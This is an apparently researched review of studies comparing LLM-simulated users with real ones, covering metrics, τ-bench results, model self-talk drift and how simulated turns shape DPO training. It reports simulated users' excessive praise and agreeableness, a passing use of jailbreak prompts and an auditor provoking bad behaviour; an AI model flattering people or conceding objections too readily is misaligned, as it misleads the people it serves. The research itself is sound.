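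The claim that better assistants make worse simulators is too strong as a general rule. It rests on two pairs of prompted models, and the models within each pair differ in more than size. Newer evidence from the 24-simulator comparison is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B behaved more like real users than Llama 3.3 70B did, but two other model families improved steadily with size, and the strongest models from OpenAI and Google were the prompted assistants closest to real users on both tasks. A small direct test does suggest that assistant training is part of the problem. On writing tasks, the base version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 came somewhat closer to real users than the finished version did.

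### Guessing a real person's next message

In *Real or Robotic*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave nine open models the first user message and the chatbot's reply from real WildChat conversations. They asked the models to write the user's second message or predict that the user would leave. Like the simulated user in NVIDIA's prompts, the models had no stated goal and had to work from the transcript.

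They then compared each simulated message with the real one on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style, and calculated how strongly the two correlated across conversations. The correlation for length, for example, shows whether the simulator writes more than usual in the conversations where the real person did. Correlations were low for all nine models, and lowest for grammar.

A low correlation can reflect how hard it is to guess what a stranger will type next. The researchers also asked 12 people to do the same task, and they did no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning or style. The people were better only at matching grammar and predicting when the user would leave. With the best prompt, the models beat them on vocabulary and meaning. A simulator can therefore miss the actual message and still write something a person might have written.

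More worryingly, the simulated messages varied little. In a larger run of 100,000 conversations, the simulators matched real users best when the user's first message was polite, long and free of typos, and worst when it was rude or full of errors. Ivey and colleagues conclude that a simulator does well when the person already writes like a language model. Such a simulator will seem fine on average across many users but still represent some of them badly.

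The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Twelve prompt writers produced 50 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks or jarring instructions to try to stop the models from writing in a flowery way. One of these prompts performed worst. The best prompt simply told the model to respond as the person would. Results were broadly similar in Chinese and Russian.

None of the models was good at ending conversations. They continued between 87% and 99% of the time and predicted when real users would stop less accurately than a coin toss would. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers are out of date, but GPT-4o also failed to end conversations in the UserLM study.

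### Comparing the behaviour of 24 simulators

Correlations with individual messages don't show whether a simulator covers the full range of real users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured this coverage for 22 prompted models and two trained simulators. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, had GPT-4o extract the user's goal from each, and gave the goals to the simulators. Every simulator then talked to the same assistant, Qwen3.5-122B.

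Mehri and colleagues used a language model to describe how the user in each conversation made requests, responded to answers, gave background and wrote. The model also labelled each message with conversational acts, such as informing, rejecting or thanking. The descriptions had to leave out words that named the topic, such as "Python". The researchers converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the real and simulated conversations into 500 groups.

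Each group represents a way of behaving. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in group c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × log( P(c) / Q(c) ).

Suppose that 4% of real users give curt orders but only 1% of simulated ones do. If P is the distribution of real users' behaviour and Q that of simulated users, this group adds 0.04 × log 4, or about 0.055, to KL(P‖Q). The divergence is therefore large when simulated users rarely show behaviour that is common among real ones. Swapping P and Q measures behaviour that is overrepresented in simulation.

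The main score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, reflects both. It averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint. A score of 0 means identical behaviour, and a score of about 0.69 means no overlap when using natural logarithms.

| Simulator | Coding | Writing | Coding: requests only | Coding: communication style only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
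| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 0.126 | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 | 0.163 | 0.417 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 | 0.229 | 0.356 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 | 0.279 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 | 0.408 | 0.682 |

The first row compares real users with other real users who had similar goals. On coding, even the best simulators were almost nine times as far from real users as these users were from each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro made its requests in fairly realistic ways, but its style was very different from that of real users. UserLM-8b had the most realistic style of all 24 simulators, as expected for a model trained on WildChat. As Mehri and colleagues note, this training probably also makes its overall result look too good.

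People appear to find the clusters meaningful. When shown two descriptions from one cluster and one from another, 15 annotators picked the odd one out 87% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The ranking of simulators barely changed with other clustering methods or numbers of clusters.

Mehri and colleagues found that the simulators did better on coding than on writing, while Ivey and colleagues found that programming was harder to simulate than stories. The two results are compatible. Users working on a story often just continue it, so their next message is easy to predict from the text. Mehri and colleagues ignored the subject matter and compared how people go about the task, and their writing category included any written product, not only stories.

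### Behaviour that simulators capture, miss and invent

To explain the scores, Mehri and colleagues sorted the groups by whether they consisted of real users, simulated users or a balance of both, then looked for terms typical of each kind. They report this analysis for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding.

Gemini reproduced how real users work through a problem. Its simulated users asked for alternatives, rejected proposed solutions and pointed out errors in the code, so they were not merely agreeable. Gemini did not reproduce terse, businesslike users who issue commands and treat the assistant as a tool. The terms for missed behaviour also include several fragments, such as "does respond" and "lack correction", which probably come from descriptions of people who read the first answer and never wrote back.

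The simulated users' invented behaviour was mostly enthusiasm. Typical terms were "thanks awesome", "consistent positivity" and "formal pleasantries", along with greetings and farewells. Deleting thank-yous, as NVIDIA did, would remove some of this but wouldn't add the missing curt users.

On both tasks, UserLM-8b's score for invented behaviour was higher than its score for missed behaviour. Naous and colleagues found in their own simulations that the model kept starting messages with "I", "You" or "Here" and sometimes repeated an earlier message word for word. They blocked those openings, rejected repeats and discarded any message longer than 25 words. A trained simulator has fewer or different habits from the assistant's, and developers still have to read its output.

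### Who the real users are

Most of these comparisons treat WildChat as the standard, but its sample probably leans towards people in technology, because users found the free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers. The simulator comparison also used only English conversations. A simulator that matches WildChat perfectly might still represent a hospital's patients or a bank's customers poorly.

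The real users talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5. A better assistant gives people less to complain about, so part of the measured difference may come from the difference between the assistants. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an extracted goal loses context the person had.

Real users don't always write the text they send. Some paste in a draft from one chatbot and ask another to improve it. A detector that flags such a message correctly identifies machine-written text, but it mistakes a real user for a simulated one, which may account for some of the ten points that real users lost with Pangram. The 81,196 WildChat conversations from one template also came from logs of real use, though they were not all typed by hand. A simulator trained on unfiltered logs would learn from both the pasted and the templated text.

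### What simulated users talk about

A goal largely fixes the topic, so most of these studies provide more evidence about how simulated users ask than about what they ask for. Mehri and colleagues clustered the users' raw messages, which reflect subject matter as well as wording, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.070 on coding and 0.249 on writing. When given a goal, it seems to stay close to the topics real users discuss in coding but to move further from them in writing, where the user has more to decide.

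Simulators also differ in how often they add requirements to the task. Naous and colleagues ran ten conversations on each of 65 coding and maths tasks. GPT-4o added a requirement that was not in the task in 1.1% of conversations, and UserLM-8b did so in 43.8%. UserLM-8b might supply an example for testing the code, insist on a function name or forbid a built-in command. Its ten conversations on a task also shared fewer words with each other than GPT-4o's did. No people did these tasks, so it isn't clear whether 43.8% is realistic or far too high, but GPT-4o, at 1.1%, was almost always just following the task it was given.

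The comparison by Liu and colleagues, described in the first section, is still the clearest evidence that simulated users tend towards certain requests. Given the same job-application tasks, simulated users asked for guidance, while real users asked for edits.

When a simulated user has no goal, the model has to choose the direction of the conversation itself. Ivey and colleagues found that models in this situation guessed the content of a follow-up about as well as other people did. This is evidence that model-written follow-ups aren't wildly off topic, but they could still be less varied than real ones, because a model that always picks the most likely follow-up can score well without ever writing an unusual one.

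### Do different models write the same user?

Using several models may not make simulated users much more varied. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 language models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed just two clusters, with time as a river or as a weaver. It concluded that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets. In the answers that the original researchers shared, from 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weavers in 3.3%. The answers therefore contain one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. Answers about time were also among the least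 varied across the 12 topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to the baseline. The original paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to the same prompt will look alike by that standard. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still passed the original similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody collected answers from people, who may also often write about rivers.

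This work studied answers to requests, so applying it to user turns is an extrapolation. Choosing what to ask next is also an open-ended task, though, and a simulator with no goal could well keep returning to the same few questions. The long tail of unusual answers is encouraging because a different prompt may bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

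The direct evidence on user turns comes from Mehri and colleagues, who compared their 24 simulators with each other. The divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of these comparisons, while no simulator came closer to real users than about 0.25. Models from the same family were the most alike, and UserLM-8b differed most from the rest. All the simulators had the same prompt and goals, which makes them more alike. Even so, swapping one assistant model for a similar one adds little. Randomly alternating between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence from real users on coding only from 0.246 to 0.226, and pairing two similar simulators didn't help.

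### Where self-talk drifts

In long conversations between two models, the topic can also drift because each reply builds on the last. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) reports that when two copies of the model talked without a task, they soon turned to consciousness or their own existence in 90% to 100% of conversations. They then moved on to thanking each other, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

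Neither copy was playing a user, so this is evidence about model text in general. In Anthropic's automated audits, which are slightly closer to user simulation, the model had a specific task or role and still reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In the published example, an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and only the tested model drifted.

The topic depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, from the same online summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists the most common topic for several Claude models over 200 conversations each. For Sonnet 4 it was consciousness, in about 72% of conversations. Opus 4.6 mostly discussed whether it was being performative, Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself, and Mythos Preview uncertainty. So newer models still drift, but a developer can't assume they will drift to the same topic.

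Some of these conversations end in dull repetition rather than spiritual bliss. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes models with an ordinary assistant prompt talking to themselves for 30 turns from five open-ended starting messages. In one run, the two sides ended up repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale". The final states were roughly consistent across the starting messages, so they seem to depend more on the model than on the opening.

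Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that a bias too slight to notice in one reply grows when a model keeps building on its own output. For example, if each turn had a 3% chance of moving to a favourite subject and the conversation never came back, 9% of conversations would have moved there after three turns and 60% after 30. On this account, NVIDIA's three-turn dialogues would show very little drift, but longer synthetic conversations may show more. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B moved noticeably away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of self-talk.

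Giving the simulated user a goal probably limits the drift that occurs when a model talks to itself. In the comparison of 24 simulators, Qwen3.5-122B played both the user and the assistant, but the user had a task. Its divergence from real users on coding was 0.387, near the middle of the 24.

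## How cooperation, disclosure and frustration differ

Someone who writes "too long. and it was 6 people not 20" is curt but helpful, because the message gives the assistant two specific problems to fix. Politeness is only one part of cooperation, and a simulated user can be realistic in one part and unrealistic in another. Users also differ in how readily they accept the assistant's suggestions, how they react to its mistakes and when they give up. Some state nearly everything they want in the first message, a habit known as front-loading, while others give the details one at a time.

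*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) makes similar distinctions among difficult users. Drawing partly on marketing research, it separates impatience, which can be expressed as abuse, threats or urging, from incomplete messages, which people write to save effort. A simulated user can therefore show impatience by insulting the assistant while still supplying every detail.

### 451 people in place of the simulated customer

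*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on these behaviours. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent that can look up and change records serves the customers of an airline and a shop. An LLM normally plays the customer, following a written instruction that gives the customer's goal and constraints. A program then checks whether the agent left the database in the right state.

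The researchers kept the tasks and the agent, GPT-5.2, but replaced the simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and collected three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then ran 31 LLM simulators on the same tasks.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human customer typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, failed the identity check, tried again with a user ID, and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns. With GPT-4o as the customer, it took three. GPT-4o wrote in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number when asked for it, and confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message that ended with thanks.

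Overall, only 1% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's turns. GPT-4o used a politeness marker such as "please" or "sorry" in 49% of turns, and people did so in 15.3%. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty more often, in 14.6% of turns compared with 7.3% for people, even when its instruction was clear.

### How the index works

The study groups its measures into four behavioural dimensions. Communication style includes turn length, politeness and the use of dashes. Information pattern includes front-loading (the share of a user's words that fall in the first two turns) and the number of identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn. Clarification includes expressions of doubt or certainty and several kinds of question. Error reaction includes emotional words, accusations and changes of strategy.

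The front-loading measure partly reflects the length of the conversation. A customer who finishes in three turns will say most of their words in the first two, however they spread the details.

For each measure, the researchers compared the simulator's value, M, with people's value, H, using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

Identical values score 100. GPT-4o's short turns score about 6.7, which is 100 × 2 × 1 / (1 + 29). Its politeness scores about 48, because 49% and 15.3% are closer in proportion.

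The coefficient depends on the ratio between the two values, so small differences in rare behaviour lower the score a lot. UserLM-8b expressed certainty in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people, which gives a score of 17. GPT-4o's score for politeness is much higher, although its gap in percentage points is more than three times as large. The coefficient also compares only averages, so a simulator could match people's politeness by making every customer slightly polite, when in reality a few customers are very polite and most are not.

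A dimension's score is the average of its measures. The User-Sim Index then averages the four dimension scores with two others. One compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings. The other compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers, at five levels of task difficulty.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Agent success | Index |
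|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 89.9 | 61.7 |

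The first row compares the three groups of human participants with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, scoring almost 17 points below that human comparison. Style was the weakest dimension for most simulators, and their highest style score was 60.8. Newer models were not reliably better, since the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, 13 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The score for agent success varies little between these simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as closely as another group of people did, yet its index was only 60.3. Unrealistic behaviour therefore doesn't always distort how often the agent succeeds.

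The researchers also tried to correct the behaviour by prompting GPT-5-mini, on 50 of the tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Politeness fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to people's 11%, and front-loading fell from 43% to 38%, closer to their 32%. But uncertainty, which had been close to people's rate at 7%, rose to 13%, emotional language became rarer, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. One prompt on 50 tasks is weak evidence about prompting in general, but it shows that correcting one part of cooperation can make another less realistic.

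### Why a simulator trained on human turns scored so low

UserLM-8b was trained on real users' messages and came closer to real users than prompted assistants did on most of the tests in the previous section. But on τ-bench, 21 of the 27 prompted assistants did better.

UserLM-8b's size alone can't explain its score, because the prompted Qwen2.5-7B is slightly smaller and scored 7.5 points higher. Most of the difference comes from information pattern and clarification, with UserLM-8b about 20 points behind on each. But its error reactions were the third most realistic of the 31 simulators.

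The task is probably a large part of the explanation. UserLM-8b learned to chat from a one-sentence intent that left out the details, whereas a τ-bench customer must track exact names, order numbers and conditions, and reveal them at the right moment. UserLM-8b used 4.8 identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people, and in some conversations it introduced itself as a customer service agent. The researchers attribute the poor results of all four specialised simulators in the study to weak instruction-following. This is plausible for UserLM-8b, which, unlike Qwen2.5-7B, had no general instruction-following training.

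The metric may also have lowered UserLM-8b's score. As the certainty example shows, a simulator loses many points for a habit that people rarely have. A sixth of the index also depends on filling in a survey, which UserLM-8b never learned to do. But even without the survey, UserLM-8b would score 60.9, below Qwen2.5-7B's 68.8.

More recent work suggests that a simulator trained on human turns can score well on this index if it also learns to play a role. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, then used reinforcement learning on a range of simulation tasks. The resulting model beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same index. UserLM-8b's low score is therefore a reason for caution about using a chat simulator for scripted customer service, but only weak evidence against training on human data.

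### Easier customers and kinder ratings

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, with a success rate of up to 77.8%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* calls this an "easy mode" in which the simulated customers volunteer information, stay patient and help the agent recover from its errors.

The agent did worse with all four specialised simulators, including UserLM-8b, than with people. This doesn't show that the simulators are difficult in the way real users are, because an agent will also fail if a simulated customer gives a wrong order number or starts replying as the agent.

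Phan and colleagues found a larger gap with a GPT-5.5 agent, which succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when three leading assistants played the customers and 63.6% when people did. But 63.6% is also the earlier study's figure for GPT-5.2. If they took their human baseline from that study, some of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier customers.

Simulated users also rate their experience with the agent more generously than people do. After each τ-bench conversation, the human customer filled in a survey, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversation. When asked whether the agent felt human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes"), GPT-5.1 answered an average of 1.11 steps higher than people did, which is more than half the length of the scale. Its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale, and it gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent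 again. However, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The benchmark's own check didn't agree well with people either. People said that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement must come from customers' mistakes, since a customer who is told that a refund has gone through can't look in the database. Still, neither the check nor GPT-5.1 can substitute for the customer's opinion.

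### Praise, promises and large requests

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, from September 2025, looks at less scripted conversations. In 2,124 of them, 146 people used an assistant to plan trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a new skill. LLMs given user profiles held another 1,856 conversations on the same kinds of task. GPT-4o labelled most of the behaviour, and its labels matched a manual check at least 89% of the time.

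| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Gave no feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Were polite | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Tokens per user turn | 37 | 178 |
| User turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The most telling result is that simulated users promised to follow the assistant's advice, while people mostly took the advice and moved on without saying what they would do with it. A simulated user who closes with "Thanks, I'll follow your plan" has accepted the suggestions without the hesitation of someone who has to pay for the trip or cook the meal.

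Nearly all the people who weren't polite were neutral, and only 0.14% were impolite. Purely negative feedback was also rare, at 2%. Indifference is most of what simulated users lack, at least in this setting, so making them rude in response to these findings would still leave them unrealistic.

Front-loading also appeared in the experiment in a different form. Except in gift-giving, simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the outset, while people built theirs up step by step. Simulated users' questions also depended less than people's did on what the assistant had already said.

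As in τ-bench, simulated users gave more generous ratings than humans did. On a scale from 0 to 2, simulated users rated the practicality of the advice 1.997. Human annotators who read the same conversations rated it 1.820, and human users rated it 1.573 in their own conversations.

The comparison is flawed because the two groups talked to different assistants. People got a random model from one of several companies, while simulated users always got one from OpenAI's GPT series. The replies to people were more than twice as long, which could explain why people wrote less or felt less need to answer with enthusiasm. It's hard to see how longer replies could explain the difference between 14% and 96% for promises. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), both groups used the same agent, and politeness markers still appeared in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones, although the turns were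 about equally long.

### Reactions to a bad assistant

The τ-bench study is weakest on how users react to agent errors. It counts emotional words and changes of strategy across all user turns, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. One of its examples shows the difference these counts are meant to capture. When an agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, the human customer replied "Wrong reservation", then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, apologised for not knowing which booking was right and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip.

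Researchers have to control an assistant's errors to measure reactions to them properly. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) did this with two shopping assistants. One was helpful, and the other misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched a degraded catalogue. 897 paid participants held 4,146 conversations, shopping as if for themselves, then reviewed each turn and reported how they had felt. Their average frustration was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, and their average satisfaction was 0.38 with the helpful assistant and 0.23 with the bad one.

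The researchers then built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, with instructions that real users aren't wordy and that it should quit if it became too annoyed. The second was also given three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. Even when those conversations were all with the good assistant, the second and third simulators reacted to the bad assistant much as people did. They showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations. The prompted simulator adapted less realistically, despite the instruction about quitting. All three remained statistically distinguishable from people.

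This is better evidence than word counts, but it still relies on an LLM judge to detect the simulated users' frustration. When the judge read human conversations, its frustration scores correlated only weakly with what participants had reported (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human readers did no better, at 0.12. Much of people's annoyance doesn't show in what they write. A simulator could therefore reproduce every visible sign of frustration and still calmly continue a conversation that a real user would leave without complaining.

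### Paid participants and real users

Most of this evidence comes from people who were acting, which could distort the comparison in either direction. A τ-bench participant has no real air purifier to return, can't decide halfway through that the refund isn't worth the trouble, and is paid at the end. Someone paid to finish a task may put up with an agent that a real customer would abandon, or may type as little as possible to finish sooner. Participants in the planning experiment averaged 14.5 conversations each over two to three hours, so fatigue may also have shortened their messages.

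The quality control in the τ-bench study may also have made the human group more patient. GPT-5 screened the conversations and discarded those in which participants didn't follow the role or make a reasonable effort, and a participant who lost patience could easily look like one who wasn't trying. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a human reviewer had accepted.

Logs of real use don't have this problem. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues published realsim, the framework used to compare 1,000 real and simulated conversations in the first section. The real users came to a chatbot with their own tasks, in 16 domains from cybersecurity to songwriting. The framework compares conversations on eight dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, length, language and errors.

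The paper reports the total variation distance for several dimensions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. A distance of 0 means that real and simulated users behave alike on average.

| Simulated user | Feedback | Personal details | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 6.7 | 22.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 45.4 | 49.6 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tailored persona | 45.3 | 77.7 | 18.7 |
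| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 27.5 | 58.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored persona | 27.3 | 91.5 | 2.1 |

The simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real ones and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. Liu and colleagues say they lack friction, meaning the errors, gaps and complaints that make a real user hard to help. Part of this gap may be closing, since GPT-5.2 came far closer to real users' emotions than GPT-4o-mini did and made grammatical errors about as often as real users. But giving the model a persona to suit the task, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic who asks about managing the disease, made it reveal far too much about itself.

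UserLM-8b does best here, the reverse of its result on τ-bench. The tasks are ordinary chats like those it was trained on, and it also has the advantage of the data overlap mentioned in the first section.

Customer-service logs give similar results. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. Real customers often expressed strong negative emotion, while simulated messages were more polite and mostly neutral or positive. The gap may be wider than measured, because the researchers removed harmful content such as hate speech from the logs. *TRACER* (2026) describes real customers as terse and tending to reveal information bit by bit. It found information overload in 78% to 87% of samples from prompted Gemini and Doubao models.

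Simulated users are therefore too polite, give too much praise, disclose too much and lack negative emotion when compared with real users, not only with paid actors. There is less evidence on how they react to errors, because logs rarely contain different users' responses to the same mistake.

### Customers who decide not to buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) best answers the objection about stakes, because the customers it studied were deciding whether to spend their own money. It covers 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of them.

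Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each and asked Claude to write the customer's next message from the real conversation so far and the customer's profile. An LLM then rated the real and simulated messages on the same five-step scale, from resisting to deciding to buy. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The share that seemed to be considering a purchase was 21.9% for real messages and 40.1% for simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated messages showed the customer considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones.

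On average, the simulated messages were 0.40 steps too interested for people who didn't buy and 0.09 steps too interested for people who did. Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. With that instruction, the messages were 0.10 steps too interested for non-buyers and 0.19 steps too resistant for buyers. The gap between the two groups' errors only fell from 0.31 to 0.29 steps, and Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem.

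That conclusion is doubtful, because the simulator has no information about who will later pay. Even a simulator that predicted the next message as well as the conversation so far allowed would, on average, overestimate the interest of people who later left and underestimate the interest of people who later paid, since the next message is itself a clue to the outcome. Small errors in opposite directions are therefore expected even from a perfect simulator. The study shows that a simulator with an ordinary prompt overstates customers' interest, but it also suggests that one added instruction can remove most of the average error. The evidence covers a single service in one country, and no person checked the labels.

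The study also can't confirm the claim in its title. Chen sampled only points at which the real customer had written something, and asked the simulator to write something too, so no simulated customer could walk away. The WildChat tests in the previous section did let simulators walk away, and the prompted assistants rarely did.

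## How a model-written turn affects a preference pair

In the cover-letter example, the user's message can change what the assistant learns, even though preference tuning never teaches the assistant to write "too long. and it was 6 people not 20" or the polite version of the same complaint. The formula that training minimizes shows where this can happen.

### The loss

Olmo 3 and *TurnWise* both used direct preference optimization (DPO). In the form given by Lambert, its loss is

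L(θ) = −E [ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ) ].

- x is the context. At the second turn, it consists of u1, a1 and u2.
- y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected replies, the two candidates for a2.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y after reading x, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference tuning.
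- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model has to stay to the reference.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs in the dataset.

Each logarithm measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began. At the start, both are zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen reply's logarithm rises relative to the rejected one's. This can happen even when both replies become less likely, if the rejected one drops further, and Lambert notes that it often does. The lost probability then goes to replies outside the pair.

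The derivation explains what the context can and can't do. Suppose that every reply has a score r(x, y), and that a labeller prefers y_c to y_r with probability σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ). The model that earns the highest average score, minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference, is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the context, so it cancels when one reply's score is subtracted from the other's, which leaves the expression inside σ.

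Anything in the context that raises or lowers both replies' scores equally has no effect on what the model learns. A simulated user therefore changes what the model learns only by making a particular kind of reply look better than others.

### Why user turns normally receive no loss

The log-probability of a reply is a sum over the reply's own tokens:

log π_θ(y | x) = Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)).

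The user's words appear only to the right of the bar, as context. The sum doesn't reward the model for predicting them, so the assistant isn't trained to write like the simulated user.

If a developer forgot to mask the context in an ordinary DPO pair, it would make no difference. The context is the same for both replies, so its log-probability would cancel in the subtraction. This depends on the two sides having identical user turns and on the loss summing log-probabilities. Some DPO variants average over tokens instead, so when the replies differ in length, the log-probability of an unmasked context would be divided by two different numbers and a small part of it would remain.

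Masking matters more in supervised fine-tuning, where there is no second reply to the same prompt to cancel out the prompt's effect on the loss. Lambert describes two common choices. Some developers train only on the last assistant turn, and others mask the user's turns but train on every assistant turn, including the early replies to simulated messages. Neither teaches the model to write user turns. But Lambert says only that developers leave prompts out of the loss "in many cases", and fine-tuning without masking teaches the model to produce simulated user messages as well as replies. Synthetic conversations in a pretraining corpus have the same effect, because pretraining teaches the model to predict every token.

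Preference data does not always have a shared context to keep the user turns from affecting training. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), which trains assistants to use software tools, compares whole multi-turn conversations of different lengths. In its examples of asking for missing details, the chosen conversation is consistently the longer one. Because the user turns differ between the two sides, leaving them unmasked would train the model towards one simulated user and away from another. Methods such as KTO, which learn from single replies marked good or bad, have no second side to share a context with.

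Even when the pairs are ordinary and the masking is correct, a model-written turn can still affect training by changing which contexts are in the data, which replies the candidate models write, or which reply is labeled as preferred.

### Which contexts are in the data

The loss averages over the contexts the developer collected, so if simulated users rarely complain, few pairs will teach the assistant to handle complaints. Simulated users can also complain as often as real users do, but at the wrong moments.

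*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses WildChat conversations in which the assistant explicitly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. It compares the real user's next message with a simulated one written from the same point. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

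That simulator's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of the positions judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, while real users disputed 19% and 24%. If the assistant were right half the time, 70% of simulated objections would be justified (49 out of 70), compared with 56% of real ones (24 out of 43).

In a preference pair, the better reply to a justified objection is usually to concede. Most objections in this simulator's data would deserve a concession, so an assistant trained on it could learn to concede too easily to real users, whose objections are weaker evidence of a mistake. Nobody has tested this by training an assistant. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators responded to challenges and endorsements much as real users did, so the problem isn't universal.

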